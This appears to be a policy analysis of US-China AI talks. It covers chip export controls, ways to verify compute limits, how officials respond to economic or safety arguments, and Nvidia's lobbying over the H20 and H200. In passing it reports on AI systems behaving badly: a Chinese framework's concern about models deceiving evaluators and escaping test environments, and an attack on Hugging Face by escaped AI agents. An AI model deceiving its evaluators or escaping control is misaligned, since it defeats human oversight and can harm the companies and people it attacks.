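McGuire could reply that Chinese companies still want American chips. They applied for millions of them, and when he was writing they could legally rent more from American cloud firms. But this is evidence of what companies want, not of what the Chinese government wants, and Beijing agreed to a safety dialogue without getting the controls lifted.

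Beijing's confidence supports his second premise, though. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to capture nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026. China could still have far fewer chips than the US, so this is compatible with McGuire's 2%, but it suggests that China expects to catch up. Greater domestic supply would also make US pressure less useful, since Washington can threaten to withhold only what Beijing still needs.

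### What Chinese officials and scholars want

In September, Beijing rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A Global Times editorial, quoted in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, argued that shutting China out of AI research would itself raise the risk of losing control of AI.

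Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

Yet the Chinese government shares many of Amodei's worries. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 identifies risks from models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found that a Chinese plan for AI standards showed growing concern about loss of control. But Framework 3.0 is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, and it gives no outside evaluator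 a right to watch a model during training.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, China might agree to test models or keep them away from terrorists, but would reject a cap that locked in an American lead.

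Some Chinese scientists go much further than their government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and quotes a briefing in which he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, has an obvious interest in collecting such statements. The statements also don't show how much influence the speakers have.

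*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, a network of existing organisations whose leaders include a former vice foreign minister and an adviser to China's cabinet. The network represents China abroad and advises the government, but when the paper was written it did not appear set up to test frontier models. Meanwhile, Beijing was increasingly treating AI as a source of economic growth.

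Mallaby heard much the same on an eight-day visit. People raised AI safety unprompted in many of his roughly 30 conversations, but his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party was largely unwilling to do anything but accelerate AI development.

Beijing will restrict its own companies when it sees a reason to. In October, two ministries proposed limits on exporting 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies might need permission to export models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. An analyst at the research firm Omdia saw the proposal as a response to Western restrictions, and both explanations could easily be true.

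The draft might even stop Chinese labs from publishing their most powerful models for anyone to download, which Mallaby wants a treaty to do. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model.

### Why not talk now?

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wants narrow talks on extreme risks, like McGuire. He rejects "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable.

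But Singer thinks progress is possible without a bigger American lead. He points out that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Jack Clark of Anthropic called similar to his company's. The two countries could compare how they organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, without sharing the prompts that extract sensitive information or the specialist biological data that goes into models.

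Another analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests deciding what to share by comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. This approach is sensible, but officials would have to estimate both numbers before sharing anything, and a method for finding dangerous abilities could also help a lab strengthen them.

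A stronger objection to McGuire is that pressure may create the hostility it is meant to overcome. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One country arms or restricts trade to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both end up worse off. Mallaby calls the chip controls "an act of aggression" and would consider trading some of them for a safety agreement. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, argues that attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, adds that the controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that China must not depend on anyone for critical technology.

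McGuire answers that the hostility already existed. He told Mallaby that the Biden administration had considered managing AI jointly with China and judged this much riskier than a large American lead, partly because Beijing already treated the United States as its main adversary. He also pointed out that, during a far more dangerous rivalry, Washington quietly helped Moscow with technology to stop anyone from using a stolen nuclear weapon.

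That example supports his critics' view at least as much, because the two governments cooperated on a narrow safety problem when neither had won the arms race.

McGuire's fourth premise implies that a bad enough scare could make Beijing cooperative. Schaefer thinks a major security incident might change Beijing's mind about openly released models, but she suspects from its handling of COVID-19 that it would close itself off rather than share what happened. If so, Washington should want a working incident channel before the first serious accident.

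### A deal that Washington would reject

The American political scientist Robert Putnam explained in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) how two leaders can want the same agreement and still fail to make it. A leader who negotiates abroad plays two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home whose support the agreement needs. A government's win-set is all the agreements those people would accept, and a deal is possible only if the two governments' win-sets overlap.

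Let *L* be how strictly both countries limit AI development and *R* how much relief from chip controls Washington gives China, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose that:

- Beijing accepts a deal if *L* is at most 2 points higher than *R*. It will take mild limits for its own reasons, but wants chips in return for anything stricter.
- A president who wants an agreement accepts if *R* is no higher than *L*.
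- China hawks in Washington accept only if *R* is 0.

| Deal | *L* | *R* | Beijing | President | Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint testing rules | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips for safety | 6 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same limits, no chips | 6 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

Beijing and the president could agree to strict limits if the deal also gave China enough chips. If the hawks can block a deal, it can't include any chips (*R* = 0), and the limits can be no stricter than *L* = 2. That leaves roughly the measures that Trump and Xi have discussed.

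The example also illustrates the disagreement between McGuire and his critics over whether maximum pressure works. If it does, Beijing might accept limits up to 6 points above *R*, and strict limits without chips would become possible. If pressure backfires, Beijing might refuse any limit for which Washington doesn't fully compensate it. Even joint testing rules would then fail, leaving only the incident channel.

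Pressure could also change which deals Washington would accept. A country that is 24 months ahead gives up more by agreeing to a limit than one that is 8 months ahead, so a lead long enough to persuade Beijing to agree could make Washington refuse. McGuire expects any constraints on the United States to be modest, and a long lead would let American labs slow down without losing first place, but he does not explain why a president with such a lead would sign.

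China hawks certainly have support, though it is unclear whether they can veto a deal. After the Beijing summit, Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. In April, a House committee advanced several bills to tighten export controls, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Even MacCarthy and Schonander, who argue for modest cooperation, would keep export controls out of the talks.

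But Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China over the hawks' objections, and he asked for money in return, not limits on AI. In the terms of the example, *R* went up while *L* stayed at 0. A president can relax export rules without a vote unless Congress forbids it, so the hawks' power to block chip sales depends on how much the president cares about their support.

They could block a treaty much more easily, because that takes only 34 senators. Senators do not divide neatly by party on the subject. When Semafor asked three of them about the AI dialogue in May, the Republican James Lankford supported it, the Democrat Andy Kim was open to it, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China could be trusted and feared it would steal intellectual property.

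More deals could win approval in Washington if chip sales were less dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the US could reliably check how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules. Hawks who worry about military use might accept that, but those who want China to have less computing power for any purpose would not.

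### Could each side catch the other cheating?

McGuire writes that any AI agreement with China would be "impossible to verify". This is a serious objection to a limit on development, because suspicion alone could restart the race. But "any" is too strong, since a channel for communicating about incidents needs hardly any verification.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check both that a country's declared data centres are doing what it claims and that it has no undeclared ones.

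Declared data centres are easier to monitor than secret ones. Inspectors could compare a company's account of its training runs with the site's power use, the data passing between its chips, or the chips' own records. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices needed did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Until these devices improve, a determined government could probably disguise a forbidden training run as a permitted one. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying could start much sooner, though they work only if somebody talks or makes a mistake. Monitoring equipment at declared sites would not reveal secret data centres.

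The draft halt agreement relies on tracking chips, or **chip accounting**, which is feasible because chip production has bottlenecks. For example, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

Accounting is weakest for chips that companies bought before it began. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest but might fail to account for roughly a million. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, which are expanding.

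Inspections need no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now. But they take a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot watch a site continuously or check buildings they don't know about.

Cheaper methods could help between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates one new technique highly and describes it as non-invasive. Trusted servers measure how quickly a chip replies to them. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, though it does not reveal what the chip is computing.

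The Chip Security Act, a bill that hawks could use to stop smuggling, would require companies to verify that exported chips stay in authorised places. Enforcing it would give the United States practice with tools that a later agreement could use. But those tools would cover American chips, and China increasingly buys Chinese ones.

The hardest task is finding a secret data centre, and how much this difficulty matters depends on the limit. Satellites can usually spot a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and unusually large cooling equipment. In one test Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

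The table compares the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues with the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in two other proposals. The calculations use an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, about 40% of an H100's peak.

| Size of secret site (H100 equivalents) | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |
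| 1,000 | Cooling looks like a hotel's or hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible, unless somebody hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 10 months |

A looser limit is far easier to enforce. Anyone secretly trying to pass 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would need a site so large that intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it. Under the stricter limit, a violator could break the agreement in a month using a site that satellites would probably miss, which is why Scher and colleagues would allow so few chips outside monitored buildings.

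But the looser limit would become useless sooner as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, though they expected technical progress to weaken it.

Koopmanschap and Barten also do not consider how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement, or what either would do about a violation. McGuire's own plan has a similar gap. He expects China to comply because superior American AI would catch it cheating, but China would have no way to catch the United States.

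### What would count for and against this view

Events in 2026 have partly borne out McGuire's predictions. As he expected, Beijing has accepted talks and a warning line but no limit on AI development. But he also wrote in May that nuclear command was probably the only military use of AI that both countries would restrict, and in November Trump and Xi endorsed human control of military decisions more broadly. Their endorsement was a vague spoken promise, so it counts only slightly against his prediction. A written rule covering non-nuclear weapons would clearly contradict it.

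A data-centre cap that protected existing owners, and so had the big cloud firms' support, would help test whether rivalry or lobbying better explains why the US rejects deals. If US officials still refused because they feared losing their country's lead, rivalry would be the better explanation. If they signed, American companies had probably been the main obstacle.

The argument about pressure is easier to test. The Commerce Department moved against Megaspeed four days after the Shenzhen summit, and Congress may tighten the controls further. If Beijing then offers limits it had refused before, that would be good evidence for McGuire's view. If it suspends the dialogue and blames the controls, that would support Triolo and Mallaby. Beijing could also keep talking and concede nothing, which would suggest that pressure had little effect on the talks.

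The strongest evidence against McGuire would be China offering to let foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres without asking for American chips in return. His argument implies that China won't make such an offer while it is only months behind the United States.

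## Do economic arguments move officials more than safety arguments?

Advocates of a US deal with China on AI can emphasize its economic benefits or the dangers it would reduce. Supporters of economic framing expect an administration that watches the stock market to do more for a proposal that promises growth or savings. Supporters of safety framing expect economic arguments to persuade the same officials to approve only inexpensive measures, since only a real fear of disaster could justify an expensive limit.

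If economic arguments move officials more, the same proposal should win more support when its backers put the economic reason first, and decisions should tend to follow the stronger commercial case. If safety arguments move them more, warnings about danger should raise support for costly limits in particular. If organised interests decide everything, the choice of argument should make hardly any difference.

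Security framing complicates the comparison between economic and safety arguments. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, lists geopolitics, economics and ethics as the three most prominent ways of framing AI policy in the United States. Politicians often use the geopolitical frame to argue against any kind of restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". An advocate who opens with the American lead in AI may therefore remind the official of a reason to refuse coordination.

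An ideal test would give officials the same proposal with randomly assigned economic or safety arguments, then record whether they backed it when doing so meant giving something up. Because cabinet members are hard to recruit and effects on policy are hard to observe, researchers have mostly had to study other people and measure other outcomes.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2021, in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They sent each office one of six messages at random. Each message told a story, gave expert information or simply introduced the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted who clicked on the links and who signed up for a webinar or attended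 it.

Emphasizing competition rather than ethics made no detectable difference to engagement. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true of both parties. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

The percentages are relative. If 50 of every 1,000 offices would have responded to the plain email, a 34% increase would mean 17 more responses.

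This is decent evidence against the idea that politicians only pay attention to economics. It is weaker evidence about the dispute over China, because neither story matches what advocates now say. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, which is at least as much a security argument as an economic one. The ethical story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A legislator could be moved by that and still think that talk of AI escaping human control is silly.

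The experiment also measured attention rather than persuasion, and a person can read a story with interest and still come away less convinced. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that narrative messages could reduce state legislators' support for the childcare policies the messages were meant to promote.

Timing matters too. Legislators in states that had not yet passed anything on AI engaged significantly more. In 2021 many legislators were in that position, and many of them were probably hearing about AI policy for the first time. An official who has spent 2026 in meetings about AI has already heard most of the stories, so a new email would probably have a smaller effect.

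### Extinction, jobs and children

Warnings of extinction change what the public believes, but not by much. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

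The existential headlines raised average ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening, which critics had predicted it would. In one experiment, headlines about existential risk seemed to lower people's estimate of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment did not reproduce the effect. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, than a catastrophe.

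In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested warnings on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They think this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Several of the researchers work for campaign organisations, which gives them a practical reason to get the answer right but also makes independent replication desirable.

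A warning about jobs, which is an economic argument, and a warning about children using chatbots, which is a safety argument, both did better than a warning about extinction. Listeners can imagine either of the first two harms happening to someone they know. These results therefore don't show that economic arguments work better than safety arguments.

Focus groups in August 2026 suggest the same. For Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), researchers planned to start with people's current worries about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then argue for regulation. They had not expected to need a real example of harm as well. When they added the attack on Hugging Face by escaped AI agents, participants found catastrophe more plausible, though many also started talking about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Focus groups cannot measure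 the size of such an effect, but the finding fits what happened in Washington that spring, when officials responded to Mythos after years of more abstract warnings.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares safety and innovation more directly. It reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between packages of rules whose features varied at random. People preferred proposals meant to make them safer to proposals meant to promote innovation. The experiment measured which purpose people want a policy to serve, which is a little different from which argument would change their minds.

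American voters still seem to prefer stricter AI rules when a pollster brings up China. In an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The pollster didn't randomly vary the question, so the survey can't show how mentioning China affected the answers, but it did make people consider a trade-off. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which reports an earlier survey experiment on arms-race messages, concluded that advocates who warn of such a race have to explain the trade-offs between policies.

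The president's own voters also care more than Democrats do about US leadership in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans considered it important for the United States to be the leader, compared with 34% of Democrats.

### Would a Treasury secretary respond the same way?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary citizens and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found that the two groups responded differently to only 19 of 162 treatments. Taken at face value, this means an advocate can learn a good deal about officials by testing messages on the public.

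Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the basic result but found a reason for caution. Of the 139 treatments left after they excluded placebos and non-political treatments, only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. If a message moves neither group, the two will look alike even if they would respond very differently to a better message.

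Elites responded differently to 43% of the 28 treatments that moved the public, and the public responded differently to 63% of the 30 that moved elites. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because picking out significant results tends to favor those inflated by chance. Still, a message that works in a survey may not work on an official.

In one study, information about public opinion swayed US executive branch staffers less than it swayed the public. Peez, in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, asked 253 staffers and 1,004 members of the public whether they supported more sanctions on Russia. Some respondents first learned that 80% of the public did, which raised support by 15.6 percentage points among the public and by 8.3 among staffers.

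A smaller share of staffers was left to persuade, since 68% already supported more sanctions, compared with 55% of the public. If half the staffers saw the poll, the margin of error on their 8.3-point effect is about 11 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the public's. The gap between the two groups' effects also shrank when Peez compared staffers with citizens of similar backgrounds.

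Even a perfect experiment on staffers would estimate an average effect, which may not predict how Scott Bessent would respond. His departmental staff check what visitors tell him, and his colleagues argue the opposite. Unlike a survey respondent, he would also have to explain his support for a slowdown to Trump and to investors.

### The H20: stopped, then allowed again

The dispute over selling AI chips to China is useful here because people made competing arguments for more than 18 months to the same president, who changed course several times. Selling chips is not a coordination proposal, but it forces a similar choice between commercial gain and caution about China.

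Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be weak enough to sell to China under American export rules. By early 2025 the administration was preparing to restrict it anyway. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had called for the restriction after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive chatbot.

In early April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. Two sources said the White House then put the H20 restriction on hold (Feng and Allyn, 2025, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*). One said this followed Nvidia's promise of new investment in American data centres. It is unclear whether Huang spoke to Trump at the dinner.

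Later that month, the White House announced the restriction after all, so the episode is not a clear example of money winning. Nvidia said the restriction would cost it $5.5 billion (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*).

OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China* describes how Huang kept lobbying by travelling with Trump, testifying to Congress and courting allies inside the White House. In July he made his case in the Oval Office, with David Sacks there to support him. Two people familiar with the meeting said Huang argued that American technology should be the world's standard, much as the dollar is, and that before the meeting ended, Trump agreed to let the chips return to China. Nvidia announced the reversal on 14 July.

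Trade talks with China are another good explanation for the change. Lutnick linked the approval to those talks, in which China had agreed to supply American companies with rare-earth magnets. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) also described an administration easing its export policy as it sought leverage in the talks. Republican senator John Kennedy gave a simpler explanation, telling *Semafor* that he thought "some CEOs talked the president into it".

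Unlike Huang's money and access, which he had both times, the trade talks could explain why he lost in April but won in July. By July, China had agreed to sell something Washington badly wanted.

### Putting a price on permission

On 11 August 2025, Trump said he had personally negotiated a further condition with Huang (Razdan, *Trump confirms deal with Nvidia chief*). Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 in China. AMD would do the same for a comparable chip (NPR, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, 2025).

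The US government's 15% share of the chips' price is the best evidence in the dispute that Trump cares about the money, because the payment doesn't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese military. But he had already approved the sales in July, so the payment can't explain that decision. It can explain the terms he set and perhaps his comfort in defending them.

Huang met Trump and Republican senators separately on 3 December (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Within days, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. This time the government would collect 25%, as a duty on chips that passed through the United States for inspection.

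The argument for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China was largely about American power, though Nvidia also stood to make a lot of money. Huang had told officials that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how officials came to believe that selling an older chip while withholding the newest ones could slow China's drive to make its own. When the Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

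One of the most successful lobbying efforts of Trump's second term presented a commercial request as a security measure, so it is hard to tell whether the commercial or the security argument persuaded him. Trump had also recently met Xi and agreed to a trade truce, which gave him a diplomatic reason to be generous.

The final rule still addressed security concerns. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions, including outside testing, checks on buyers, and a cap on exports to China at half the quantity sold for use in America. In practice, the approvals were fairly generous. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, reports that Tencent got permission to buy 150,000 chips, although in January 2025 the Pentagon had listed it as a company linked to China's military.

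The sales then stalled, mostly because of Beijing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* reports that China had told its companies to buy the H200 only in "special circumstances", and that a Commerce official told a House committee in February that, as far as he knew, the department had not approved any sales. By mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms, but Nvidia had delivered nothing. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that Trump picked Huang up in Alaska on the way to the Beijing summit, which was seen as a chance to get the deal moving. Huang's presence on the trip did not get Chinese companies to go against their government's instructions and take the chips.

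Nvidia eventually recorded $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related licensed products for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At that rate, annual sales would be less than a fifth of Huang's $50 billion estimate of China's AI market. The government's 25% share would be at most $600 million for the quarter. Nvidia stopped shipping these chips to China in November without publicly explaining why.

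Trump had to decide before anyone knew any of this. A forecast of large profits can win an official's approval even if it turns out to be wrong, which should worry anyone who plans to argue for a treaty on its economic benefits.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give a Chinese-headquartered company remote access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H200 chips. Companies already renting out more than that have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements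 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent spent months pushing for the rule, although a Treasury secretary might be expected to speak for markets and resist it. He wanted to show resolve against China's pursuit of American chips. The cabinet split much as it did over Megaspeed. On the day the rule was released, Trump told reporters that one view was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to go "down and dirty" and do what was necessary. He declined to say which was right.

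Commerce seemed keen to distance itself from the rule. Its announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commerce's reluctance may have been partly legal, since it had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules and had asked Congress for a law to change that. The House had passed such a bill, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), but the Senate had not.

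The scandal over Huang may seem to explain why officials moved. *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026) traces it from 29 October, when The New York Times reported the spying suspicions about the Megaspeed executive, to Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November. China denies the allegation, and the Justice Department had not decided whether it was true. Members of both parties soon demanded records and testimony, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

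The scandal probably affected the timing more than it affected Trump's opinion, since by Caputo and Curi's account he had twice approved action against diverted chips before it broke. Huang was still in good standing with Trump in the autumn. He visited the White House on 29 September to discuss AI safety, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). After the scandal, Lutnick found it much harder to defend delay, and Nvidia had lost its best advocate.

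The *Los Angeles Times* suggests that the affair got Trump's attention because big technology companies lost nearly $1 trillion in stock market value in one day. That fall also happened on 16 November, too late to explain a rule that officials had already written, although earlier losses at Nvidia may have contributed.

### What the four decisions have in common

The table asks whether each factor pushed towards the decision that Trump made.

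| Decision | Commercial case | Relations with China | Huang's access | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | No | Yes, a trade war was under way | No | Yes |
| H20 allowed, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Remote access restricted, November 2026 | No | No, a summit was days away | He had resigned | Yes |

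When Trump loosened the rules, money, diplomacy and access all favoured loosening, so nobody can say how much the commercial argument contributed by itself. It failed when a trade war or opposition from most of the cabinet weighed against it. Four decisions are too few to prove much, but they don't support the claim that Trump simply does whatever makes money.

Huang's victories on chip sales also provide almost no evidence about loss-of-control arguments, because the main argument against the sales was that they would strengthen the Chinese military and Chinese companies. Officials were therefore weighing economic arguments against security arguments, and the outcome doesn't show that a safety argument would have lost.

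In all four cases, too, the economic argument was for selling more. An advocate of a cap on AI development would be asking Trump to accept less business now for larger gains later. Nothing in the chip dispute shows that he would respond to that as warmly as he did to Huang.

### When the danger is to banks

Suppose a Federal Reserve official tells Bessent that a new AI model can find flaws in the software banks use to settle payments, and that criminals may have a similar model within months. This is a safety argument because it is about people misusing AI. It is also an economic argument because a long payment outage would stop wages and freeze credit, so it would make little sense to ask which framing persuaded him.

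The confusion arises because the labels answer different questions. "Safety" says where the harm comes from, and "economic" says what people stand to lose. One can ask both questions about any warning:

| | Loss of money | Loss of life or control |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does the harm** | An attack shuts down the payment system | A model helps someone release a pathogen |
| **Restraint does the harm** | A slowdown brings down share prices | A delay costs patients a new treatment |

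Huang's commercial argument belongs in the bottom left, where the loss comes from keeping American companies out of a market, and the bank warning belongs in the top left. Someone who reports that "economic arguments work on Trump" could mean either argument, but the two favour opposite policies.

A better experiment would vary the cause of the harm and the kind of harm separately. Researchers could describe the same outage to every official, but blame it on an AI model for half of them and an ordinary software fault for the other half. They could also vary whether the description emphasized the billions lost or the hospitals that couldn't pay their staff. Advocates should hire an economist if the dollar figure made the difference, or arrange an AI demonstration if the mention of AI did.

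No one has run such a test yet, but the bank warning has the same practical advantage as the Mythos demonstrations, because it concerns a problem Bessent is already responsible for. A bioweapon or a runaway model would be a worse disaster, but he could reasonably question what role the Treasury has in dealing with either.

### What a different reason can change

The best evidence that framing matters is about attention. State legislators opened links when an email gave them a story or some facts, and focus groups took catastrophe more seriously after hearing about a real attack. Whether the subject was economic didn't seem to matter much in either case. Citing a recent, specific event therefore looks more useful than choosing carefully between economic and safety arguments.

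Framing can also influence which measure an official chooses. In August 2025 the discussion moved from whether Nvidia should sell the H20 to how much the government would receive, and a fee replaced the restriction. The bank warning could have a similar effect. A Treasury secretary who hears only about banks may decide to pay for software repairs and tests of their defences, and he might also want a line to Beijing in case an attack starts there. He would have no obvious reason to limit the size of the models anyone trains.

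An advocate who wants such a limit will have to mention the larger danger at some point. Starting with the banks could still make sense, because officials who have dealt with a small AI problem may listen more carefully to warnings about a bigger one. But they may equally feel that AI no longer needs their attention.

There is much less evidence that framing changes what officials ultimately want. Bessent's basic position on chips, for example, seems not to have changed over a year of events. In November 2025 he called Nvidia's Blackwell chips "the crown jewel" and suggested that China might buy them once they were a few generations out of date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI*. In November 2026, after Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the Nvidia scandal, he said that older chips needed no further restrictions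 now that China's remote access to the latest ones had been curtailed, the Associated Press reports. Both times he was willing to let China have older chips as long as it stayed behind the United States. He can support testing and a warning line while still wanting China to stay behind, but he would have to give up that goal to support a cap that let China catch up.

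## Do advisers change a president's decision?

Even if Treasury Secretary Bessent came to support a cap on AI development, he would still have to persuade Trump. Political scientists have disagreed for half a century about how much advisers influence presidents. Winning over Bessent would achieve a great deal if advisers steer presidents, but much less if presidents choose advisers who tell them what they want to hear, because his support would then mostly reflect what Trump already thought.

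Graham Allison made the first account famous in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. In one of his models, government decisions result from bargaining among officials, who each tend to want what suits their own department. Stephen Krasner replied in 1972 that the president chooses most of these officials and sets the rules, so the bargaining takes place among people who "must share his values" (quoted in Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, 2024). On Krasner's account, Bessent has influence because Trump hired him and listens to him, and Trump could fire him or stop listening.

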